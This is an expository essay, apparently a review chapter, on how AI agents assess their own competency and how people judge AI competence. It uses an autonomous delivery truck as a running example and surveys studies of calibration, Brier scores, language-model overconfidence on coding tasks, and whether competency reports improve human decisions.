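During the trip, the truck can compare its forecasts with what happens. Repeating the full calculation at every junction would take a lot of computation, so Israelsen and colleagues describe a method that needs less. It uses a "surprise index", which measures how well the model accounts for recent events. The truck recalculates its prospects only when those events are very unlikely under the model. If a road closes or the gang turns up somewhere unexpected, the dispatcher can then recall the truck based on a current estimate.

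After the run, the truck can compare its forecast with the actual result, which helps with the next decision. In other kinds of work, an estimate made after the work is done can still affect the current task. A coding agent may finish a fix without determining whether it works, and the company must then decide whether to use it.

### An agent that checks itself with its own model

Suppose again that the truck's model treats a silent sensor as proof of an empty junction. In 1,000 simulated runs, the gang catches the truck 50 times, so the truck reports a 95 per cent chance of success. In heavy rain, its actual chance is 60 per cent. Running a million simulations would make the truck's estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong because every run would use the same faulty model.

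The other scores may not show the error. A trusted planner with the same model would choose the same road, so solver quality would be close to 1. Model validity depends on observations that contradict the model, and a silent sensor provides none until the truck meets the gang.

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent generates most of the data for its self-assessment. They point to two partial safeguards. A low score for the model casts doubt on the scores that depend on it, and an outside evaluator sets the standard, so the agent cannot lower the standard to make itself look competent. Neither safeguard helps in the rain, where the model's score is high and the forecast is wrong whatever standard the evaluator sets.

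Self-assessment is still useful for problems that the model represents. The truck can detect that every road passes the gang, or that its planner has had too little time, without a trial run. To find errors in the model itself, the bakery needs independent evidence, such as a second kind of sensor or records of real trips in the rain.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, can also test an agent's forecasts of its own success. An agent that always claims a probability c and succeeds at a rate p will have an expected score of

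(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term penalizes an inaccurate claim, and the second reflects the uncertainty that remains even when the claim is accurate. Lower scores are better.

| Actual success rate | Claimed success rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

The agent in the first row could improve its score from 0.33 to 0.24 by lowering its claim, without completing any more tasks. The agent in the last row earns a perfect score because it always fails and predicts that it will. A company could safely act on that agent's forecasts but would never give it any work. An agent can therefore be well calibrated without being competent.

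Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones, and half of its tasks are easy. If it forecasts a 60 per cent chance of success for every task, it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. If it forecasts 90 per cent for easy tasks and 30 per cent for hard ones, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its score improves to 0.15. A dispatcher who needs at least a 75 per cent chance of success would reject every task under the first set of forecasts and accept the easy half under the second.

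Researchers use the term "discrimination" for this ability to separate successes from failures. They often measure it by the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Uninformative forecasts score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. The agent that distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones scores about 0.81.

The results used to check the agent's forecasts have to come from outside its own model. If the bakery checked the truck's forecasts against runs simulated with the truck's own model, which ignores rain, a claim of 95 per cent would look perfectly calibrated.

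Accurate forecasts are also only part of what DARPA asked of its programme. As Israelsen and colleagues report, DARPA called for measures of four properties:

- Coverage: does the assessment include everything that influences competency? A truck that ignores the effect of rain on its sensors fails here.
- Correctness: does it get the effect of each influence right? The truck might include rain but underestimate the damage.
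- Fidelity: does it predict the level of competency accurately? The Brier score tests this.
- Reliability: does the agent maintain the level it stated? A truck that claims 85 per cent in October should not fall to 60 per cent in January without revising its claim.

A truck could do well on fidelity throughout a dry summer while lacking coverage, because nothing would have tested its assumption about rain.

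### Asking language models

A language model usually has no explicit model of the task from which to simulate results, so researchers ask it for the probability that it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this for 1,140 short Python tasks with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models tended to make better forecasts in the Claude family, but not in the other two.

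They then offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose tasks that each model had an even chance of being able to do, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. Each model saw the results of the contracts it had accepted before deciding on the next.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its discrimination had not improved, and turning down contracts at random would not have raised its profit. The likely explanation is that it already gave somewhat lower probabilities of success to the contracts it would fail, but had been too optimistic to act on the difference. All the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, so their bad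 decisions came mainly from bad estimates.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their stated probabilities of success rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Discrimination was significantly better at the last step than at the first for only four of the ten models. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

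*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) compares forecasts made before, during and after 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, built on the same model as the one fixing the bug, made the forecasts and could read the code but not run it. By the definition used here, the two are different agents, so the experiment only approximates self-assessment.

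| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Forecast after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The forecasts made during the task seem more realistic, but they fell by about as much on tasks the agent solved as on tasks it failed. A company that stopped work whenever the forecast dropped would have abandoned many good fixes.

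Seeing the finished code did not clearly improve the agents' estimates. Discrimination was slightly better before the task than after it for all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example), though the differences could be due to chance. In one case where the fix failed, the agent that had seen only the task gave a 45 per cent chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, a setting whose exact name it could not check. The agent that saw the finished code found the logic sound and gave 82 per cent.

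Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecast of success fell by 11 points on successful fixes and 12 on failed ones, so subtracting a constant would have worked just as well. Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 points on successful fixes and 16 on failed ones, which suggests that the search found some real faults, though the difference could also be due to chance.

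The forecasts made after the task had Brier scores of 0.40 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.36 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always forecasting each model's average success rate would have given better scores, of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively. The forecasts made after a search for bugs were also worse than this baseline.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from SWE-bench Pro's broken tasks, whose tests may have rejected correct fixes. If the tests had wrongly failed correct fixes on a third of all tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate would have been about 68 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's about 55 per cent, both still below the forecasts the models made after the task. Claude Opus 4.5's forecast would have been about right under that extreme assumption.

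In a smaller test on 25 tasks, the GPT and Gemini agents both gave higher probabilities to GPT's fixes than to Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets. A bias towards a model's own work therefore does not explain the results.

Smaller models seem to have more difficulty predicting their own success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked two small models and the much stronger GLM-5.2 to predict their success at command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone, then ran each model 32 times on every task.

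| | Success, easier set (100 tasks) | Overestimate | Success, harder set (89 tasks) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On one task from the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

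Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise success afterwards. For each task in the easier set, they gave every model the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and asked it to choose the one most likely to be correct. A random choice would have been right 42 per cent of the time, and a perfect judge 85 per cent, because some tasks had no successful attempt. Qwen3.5-9B was right 54 per cent of the time and GLM-5.2 65 per cent. A company could therefore get correct results more often from the small model by running it several times on each task, especially if something else chose among the attempts.

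### Is this the Dunning–Kruger effect?

Israelsen and colleagues compare overconfidence in agents to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did. The usual explanation is that judging the work requires the same knowledge as doing it. For example, someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and not notice.

Critics argue that the Dunning-Kruger effect in humans is partly a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone, whatever their ability, guesses that they did better than 60 per cent of people. Those in the bottom quarter beat about 12 per cent on average, so they overestimate themselves by roughly 48 points. Those in the top quarter beat about 88 per cent, so they underestimate themselves by roughly 28 points. This reproduces the familiar pattern, even though the poor performers in this example have no less insight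 into their ability than anyone else.

Luck strengthens the pattern of low scorers overestimating themselves. Some people score in the bottom quarter only because they had a bad day, so a reasonable guess based on their usual performance looks like overconfidence. Researchers can reduce this problem by using one test to group people and another to check their guesses. Psychologists still disagree about how much overestimation remains after such corrections.

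The first part of this criticism also applies to the command-line results. On the easier tasks, the weakest model overestimated itself most, as the Dunning–Kruger effect would suggest. The three models' average forecasts were all between about 77 and 86 per cent, while their success rates ranged from 42 to 73 per cent, so most of the pattern comes from weak and strong models making similar forecasts. Similar forecasts alone cannot explain why Tmax-9B, which its developers built from Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded more often than the original model but forecast slightly less success.

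Barkan and colleagues' results fit the analogy less well. Outside the Claude family, more capable models were generally no better at forecasting, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident while working on SWE-bench Verified.

The analogy fits the truck in one respect, because the same faulty model chooses the road and predicts the result. But a highly competent agent can have this problem as easily as a poor one. The truck may deliver 97.5 per cent of its loads on dry days and still be unable to tell that rain has disabled a sensor.

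### Training an agent to forecast

Because the Brier score rewards accurate claims, it can also serve as a training signal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used it to train an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in a text simulation of household tasks. With every action, the agent stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. It tried each task six times, and the training rewarded it both for succeeding and for stating probabilities close to the result.

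Before training, the agent's stated probabilities of success differed from its actual success rates by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training reduced this gap to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks. The agent mainly learnt to recognise, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell successful attempts from unsuccessful ones at the same task. Such an agent could help a dispatcher decide which jobs to assign, but would be less help in deciding when to interrupt one.

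Discrimination can look better than it is when an agent makes forecasts throughout a task. In a related experiment, Hathidara trained the agent on recorded attempts, and its discrimination in the household simulation rose from 0.52 to 0.68. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79. One likely reason is that failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step is itself a sign of failure. After Hathidara removed what step number and length could predict, the trained agent's forecasts still scored 0.63, compared with 0.53 for the untrained agent. Training therefore added some information about success, but less than the rise to 0.68 suggests.

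## How people judge an agent's competency

A dispatcher has usually watched a few of a truck's runs and formed an opinion of it before receiving the truck's forecast of its own success. Israelsen and colleagues open their paper with a remark the roboticist Rodney Brooks made to *IEEE Spectrum* in 2023. Brooks said that when we see a person do something, we quickly judge what else that person can do, but our ways of "generalizing from a performance to a competence" do not work for AI.

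### From one success to the next task

The habit that Brooks describes is an inference in four steps:

1. The agent did one task well.
2. People who do that task well can usually do certain other tasks, especially easier ones of the same kind.
3. The agent resembles people in this respect.
4. The agent can therefore probably do the other tasks.

People who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones of the same kind. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost always add fractions, because schools teach fractions first and the equations require them. An algorithmic agent may not resemble people in this way. A dispatcher who has watched an autonomous truck escape a gang through a maze of back streets might expect it to cross an empty car park, as any driver who could manage the streets would. But if the truck's planner knows only the roads on its map, the truck may not be able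 to cross the car park.

In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, Brooks describes asking ChatGPT how to get an old program of his running on a Mac with Apple's M1 chip. The reply began by mentioning the M1 and gave a clear explanation over several paragraphs. The explanation was accurate for older Macs with a different chip but completely wrong for the M1. A person who could explain the method that well would normally know which machine it worked on.

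The same assumption can also make people underrate a machine. Brooks argues that models like ChatGPT cannot reason, citing its blunders with small numbers and spatial relations. His separate reason is that such models only track how words go together. But the blunders alone would prove his claim only if anything able to reason could also do what people find easy.

How difficult people find a task is still some guide to how difficult it is for machines. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that the models of the time did better on tasks that people find easy, but found no level of difficulty low enough for people to count on either getting a correct answer or noticing a wrong one. Human difficulty was also a limited guide in Fithian's more recent analysis of software tasks, described earlier, where the time a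 task takes people predicted its difficulty for AIs well only among the longer tasks.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes a testable model of how people infer an agent's ability from its successes and failures. In this model, people assume that each agent has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. They expect the chance of success to rise with ability and fall with difficulty, so they treat success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability.

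Suppose the bakery hires a driver who is equally likely to be good or poor. Good drivers complete 98 per cent of easy runs and 70 per cent of hard ones, while poor drivers complete 80 and 20 per cent. The bakery also buys a truck that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good truck completes 85 per cent of runs, whether or not people find them hard, and a poor one completes 50 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each is good, given the result of a single run.

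| What the dispatcher sees | Driver is good | Truck is good |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard run | 78% | 63% |
| Success on an easy run | 55% | 63% |
| Failure on a hard run | 27% | 23% |
| Failure on an easy run | 9% | 23% |

A dispatcher who judges a self-driving truck as if it were a human driver will be too impressed when it succeeds on a hard run and too disappointed when it fails on an easy one.

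To test whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 per cent correctly, against 67 per cent for the average person, but its results did not correlate with how hard the problems were for people. The researchers then paid 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do, and 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do.

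For every 10 extra people in 100 who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their forecast by about 6.5 percentage points for a human and 3.2 for ChatGPT. The correct reduction for ChatGPT was about zero. Participants seem to have realised that a problem's difficulty for humans was a worse guide to ChatGPT's performance, but they still relied on it. They also revised their forecasts as the model predicts, lowering them more after failures on easy problems and raising them more after successes on hard ones.

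Most people judging an agent have seen more than one result, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran a longer experiment. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had succeeded. Humans answered 78 per cent of easy problems and 23 per cent of hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66 per cent of both correctly. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, against 13.2 for giving everything to the AI.

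When the AI had a name, appeared to type its answers and was described in the active voice, 34 per cent of participants delegated everything to it. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15 per cent did so, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make over-use of the AI as likely as possible. The mistake also lost participants little more than one answer in 20. The experiment is better evidence of the effect of a human-like presentation on the inference than of how often people over-use AI.

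ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its 82 per cent is no basis for judging a current model. The finding about how people reason may last longer, because it depends on what they know about other people.

### Guessing which abilities go together

People also have to decide which tasks are related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the "human generalization function", and give an example in which a better model produces worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, so it could never score lower than the first on a benchmark. A user who tests both may correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the first model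 only arithmetic and the second equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first gets everything right and the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks, which ranged from law to tracking the positions of football players. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left their estimates unchanged. Seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, would hardly affect their view of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds.

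Researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. Given one case where people had changed their minds and one where they had not, it identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time, so people's generalisations follow a pattern. BERT's predictions also suggest that people have a 46 per cent chance of changing their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one.

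The best-known result of the paper is that GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models compared, came last when mistakes were very costly. The score for a single question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and b is the probability a person assigns to a correct answer. The weight α sets how much a wrong answer matters. It is 1 for someone who will use the model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and 99 for someone who has to be 99 per cent sure. Vafa and colleagues averaged this score over pairs of questions and divided by the highest score possible.

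| | User needs to be 50% sure | User needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 (highest) | 0.379 (lowest) |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 (lowest) | 0.392 (highest) |

The reversal is smaller than it sounds. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly the average of 1 − b over those questions. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 therefore mean that, on average, people would give a wrong answer from either model a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right, with a difference of one or two points between the models. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes. GPT-4 made fewer, so a cautious user might still come to less harm with it.

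The figures also depend on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, not on the beliefs of people who had used the eight models. The result does support the claim that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models. A plausible reason is that people see a stronger model give more correct answers, and generalise from these to expect more of it on everything else.

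*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which participants predicted an agent's performance on one task from its performance on another. They did well when the agent was human but poorly when it was a language model. Neither experiment by Vafa and colleagues includes this comparison with human agents.

### When people expect too little

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts reading human traits into a machine with the opposite error, dismissing an ability because it does not look like the human version. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this error "anthropodenial" when people made it about animals. In the mathematics experiments, people make it when a failure on an easy problem lowers their opinion of ChatGPT too far.

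Dreyfuss and Raux also looked for this error outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions on a parenting website. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

The researchers paired real conversations whose answers parents had rated as equally useless, but one as much more reasonable than the other. They showed the reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expecting parents and the unreasonable ones to another 454. Participants' estimates of Dewey's performance fell 80 per cent further in the group that saw the unreasonable mistakes. Participants were then offered a link to either Dewey or some articles, and 39 per cent of that group chose Dewey, compared with 49 per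 cent of the other group. About 6 people (1.3 per cent) in the group that saw the unreasonable mistakes went on to use it, compared with about 15 (3.3 per cent) in the other.

Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who gave up on it probably missed out on useful answers. They may not have been unreasonable, though, since they had seen only mistakes and had no other evidence of how often Dewey made them. Odd mistakes may even be safer than plausible ones, because a parent will notice at once that an answer about baby food doesn't help with car seats, but might act on a wrong answer that sounds right.

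A company could underestimate an AI at first and overestimate it later. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a firm that chooses between people and an AI that is improving. The firm waits too long to adopt the AI, because the AI still fails at tasks any employee could do. Once the AI looks better overall, the firm gives it every task, including those that people still do better.

Studies have found that professionals can misjudge what an AI can do for them. Management consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. Radiologists who received high-quality predictions from an AI did not diagnose more accurately, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

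### Confident answers and saved time

People often have no record of an agent's earlier results, so they judge an answer by how it reads. OpenAI warned in its 2023 documentation for GPT-4, which Brooks quotes, that the model could state falsehoods more convincingly than earlier versions, and that people might rely on it too much as a result. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, tested this by comparing people's confidence in models' answers with the models' confidence, measured from their internal probabilities. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

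People can be right about the quality of an agent's answers and still misjudge how much it helps them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants in total. The 24 tasks were simple ones, such as naming an Olympic medallist or summarising a paragraph. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks.

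| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The predictions for unaided work were about right, so nearly all the error was in the predictions for work with the chatbot. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks people were 10 seconds slower with AI than without it. Writing the request took 49 seconds on average, and going through the reply took another 38. Participants probably thought about how quickly a chatbot answers and overlooked the time these two steps take. The chatbot may have been competent at giving correct answers, but participants were asked about speed, which also depends on the person using it.

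Using the chatbot did not correct this belief. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had participants do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for later tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone would have been faster. The experiment covered a single session, so it cannot show what people learn over months.

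Professionals made a similar mistake in a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected the tools to reduce their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed the tools had reduced it by 20 per cent, but the tools had increased it by 19 per cent.

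The slowdown may well have disappeared since. METR's follow-up, reported in early 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks they expected it to help with most. The gap between believed and measured speed is the more durable result, because it shows that even people who have just finished a job may not know whether the tool helped. A company that surveys its programmers about AI tools is therefore measuring the tools' perceived competency.

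### Perceived competency, trust and reliance

A belief about how well an agent will do is only one influence on whether someone uses it. Israelsen and Ahmed define trust as a psychological state in which someone willingly depends on another after considering characteristics such as competence, integrity and benevolence. Following earlier research, they divide trust into a general disposition to depend on machines, confidence in the surrounding rules and institutions, beliefs about the particular agent, and willingness to depend on it. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) adds that trust depends on how predictable the agent seems and how normal the situation is.

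Reliance is what people then do, such as sending the truck, cancelling the run or driving it by remote control.

| | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competency | The dispatcher thinks the truck will deliver 80% of its loads on time | Ask for a probability and compare it with results |
| Trust | The dispatcher feels comfortable depending on the truck | Ask how far the dispatcher agrees with statements about trust |
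| Reliance | The dispatcher sends the truck tonight | Record the decision |

Whether people use an agent depends on more than how competent they think it is. Suppose two dispatchers both think that the truck has an 80 per cent chance of success. One is sending doughnuts, for which the threshold is 75 per cent, and approves the run. The other is sending medicine and cancels, because a failure would cost nine times what a success earns, which puts the threshold at 90 per cent. Both decisions are sensible. A third dispatcher, who thinks the truck has only a 50 per cent chance, may still send it because the customer's contract requires it.

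Researchers who measure only one of the three can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the others. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) describes an experiment that measured them separately in 400 online participants. Participants could let a drone choose where to go or steer it themselves. They also predicted which place the drone would choose and whether it would succeed there, and rated its competence and their overall trust. A participant might think the drone flies very well but take over only because they expect it to choose a bad place.

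People's stated intentions are not a safe measure of reliance either. For five of Yu and colleagues' simple tasks, including "What is 27+56", about 2 per cent of one group said they would use AI, but between 21 and 54 per cent of the group that did the tasks used it.

Relying on an agent too much is usually called misuse, and relying on it too little is called disuse. Both can result from misjudging the agent's competency, but they can also have other causes. For example, a dispatcher may know exactly how good the truck is but leave it in the garage because the drivers' union objects.

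### Do competency reports help?

If people misjudge an agent because they generalise from too little evidence, the agent's assessment of its own competency might give them a better basis for judgement. The people who would most need this assessment are often not experts. Conlon and colleagues mention that soldiers who operate the Raven, a small reconnaissance aircraft, receive only ten days of training and may not know how it behaves in poor weather.

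In the main experiment on this idea, 255 online participants played the dispatcher in the doughnut problem. Each saw 40 randomly generated maps with different positions for the truck, the gang and the customer, and either approved or cancelled each run. A completed delivery earned a reward, a cancellation brought a small penalty and a capture brought a large one. Some participants saw a verbal version of the expected-outcome score, some the solver-quality score, some both and some neither.

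According to Israelsen and colleagues, participants who saw both reports did significantly better than every other group. They also trusted the truck slightly more. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* reports that the reports had a strong effect on participants' total score and a negligible effect on decision time. Neither paper gives numerical sizes for these effects, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement would justify the computation the reports require.

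Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a good sign, because a report that only made people like the truck would have raised trust more and improved decisions less. Their interpretation is reasonable, but a small average rise could also result from large changes in opposite directions, with some participants trusting the truck too much and others too little.

It is less obvious why two reports would work better than one. A bad planner already lowers the expected-outcome score, so someone who only has to approve or cancel should in principle learn nothing more from the solver-quality score. Perhaps the verbal scale was so coarse that a second report helped participants separate borderline cases, or perhaps they were more willing to act on two reports that agreed.

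Better decisions also do not prove that the reports corrected anyone's beliefs. Participants could have done well by approving every run with a good report, without forming any view of the truck. That might be good enough for the bakery, but a program could then apply the same rule and save the dispatcher's time. A human dispatcher improves on the program only by knowing something the report leaves out, such as a forecast of heavy rain.

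People may also decide more carefully just because they see a report, whatever it contains. Comparing real reports with random ones can rule this out. Israelsen and colleagues cite a later navigation experiment by Conlon and others that made this comparison and had similar findings.

The content of the reports matters a great deal if people act on it. Suppose the truck has a 95 per cent chance of success on half of all nights and only a 20 per cent chance on the other half. As before, a success earns £200 and a failure loses £600. A dispatcher who cannot tell the nights apart should cancel every run and earn nothing. With accurate reports, the dispatcher could send the truck only on the good nights, earning an average of £80 a night over all nights. If the reports were random and the dispatcher believed them, the bakery would lose an average of £70 a night.

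### From simulated trucks to real work

Another experiment that Israelsen and colleagues cite used physical robots, so that participants could see the consequences of success and failure, and had similar findings. This is some evidence that the benefit does not depend on watching an animated truck. The tasks were still simple, and participants in the truck study made one yes-or-no decision at a time. A real dispatcher may supervise a dozen trucks while answering the telephone, and may stop reading the reports after a month without problems.

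The truck's model is a more serious limitation. *A Factor-Based Framework* explains that work on the two scores assumed that everything the scores depend on was ideal, which for the truck would mean a perfect model of the task. The reports in the experiment were therefore about as trustworthy as such reports can be. In the earlier heavy-rain example, where the truck reports a 95 per cent chance of success but its real chance is 60 per cent, each run would lose £120 on average. A dispatcher who ignored the report and went by what happened the last time it rained would do better.

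An experiment could test this by giving some participants reports from a truck with a faulty model and measuring how quickly they stop believing the reports. Work by Dreyfuss and Raux suggests that the speed would depend on the kind of failure. People might abandon a good reporting system after one absurd forecast but keep using a bad one whose mistakes look reasonable.

Language models present the opposite situation to the truck study, since people are eager to use them but the models' forecasts are often poor. Some of the coding agents' forecasts described earlier were less accurate than quoting the agent's average success rate every time, and showing them to users would probably do more harm than good. Steyvers and colleagues had more success with single answers. When they reworded the models' explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people could better judge how often the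 answers were right and tell right answers from wrong ones. The models were uncertain about many of their wrong answers, but their default explanations did not show this.
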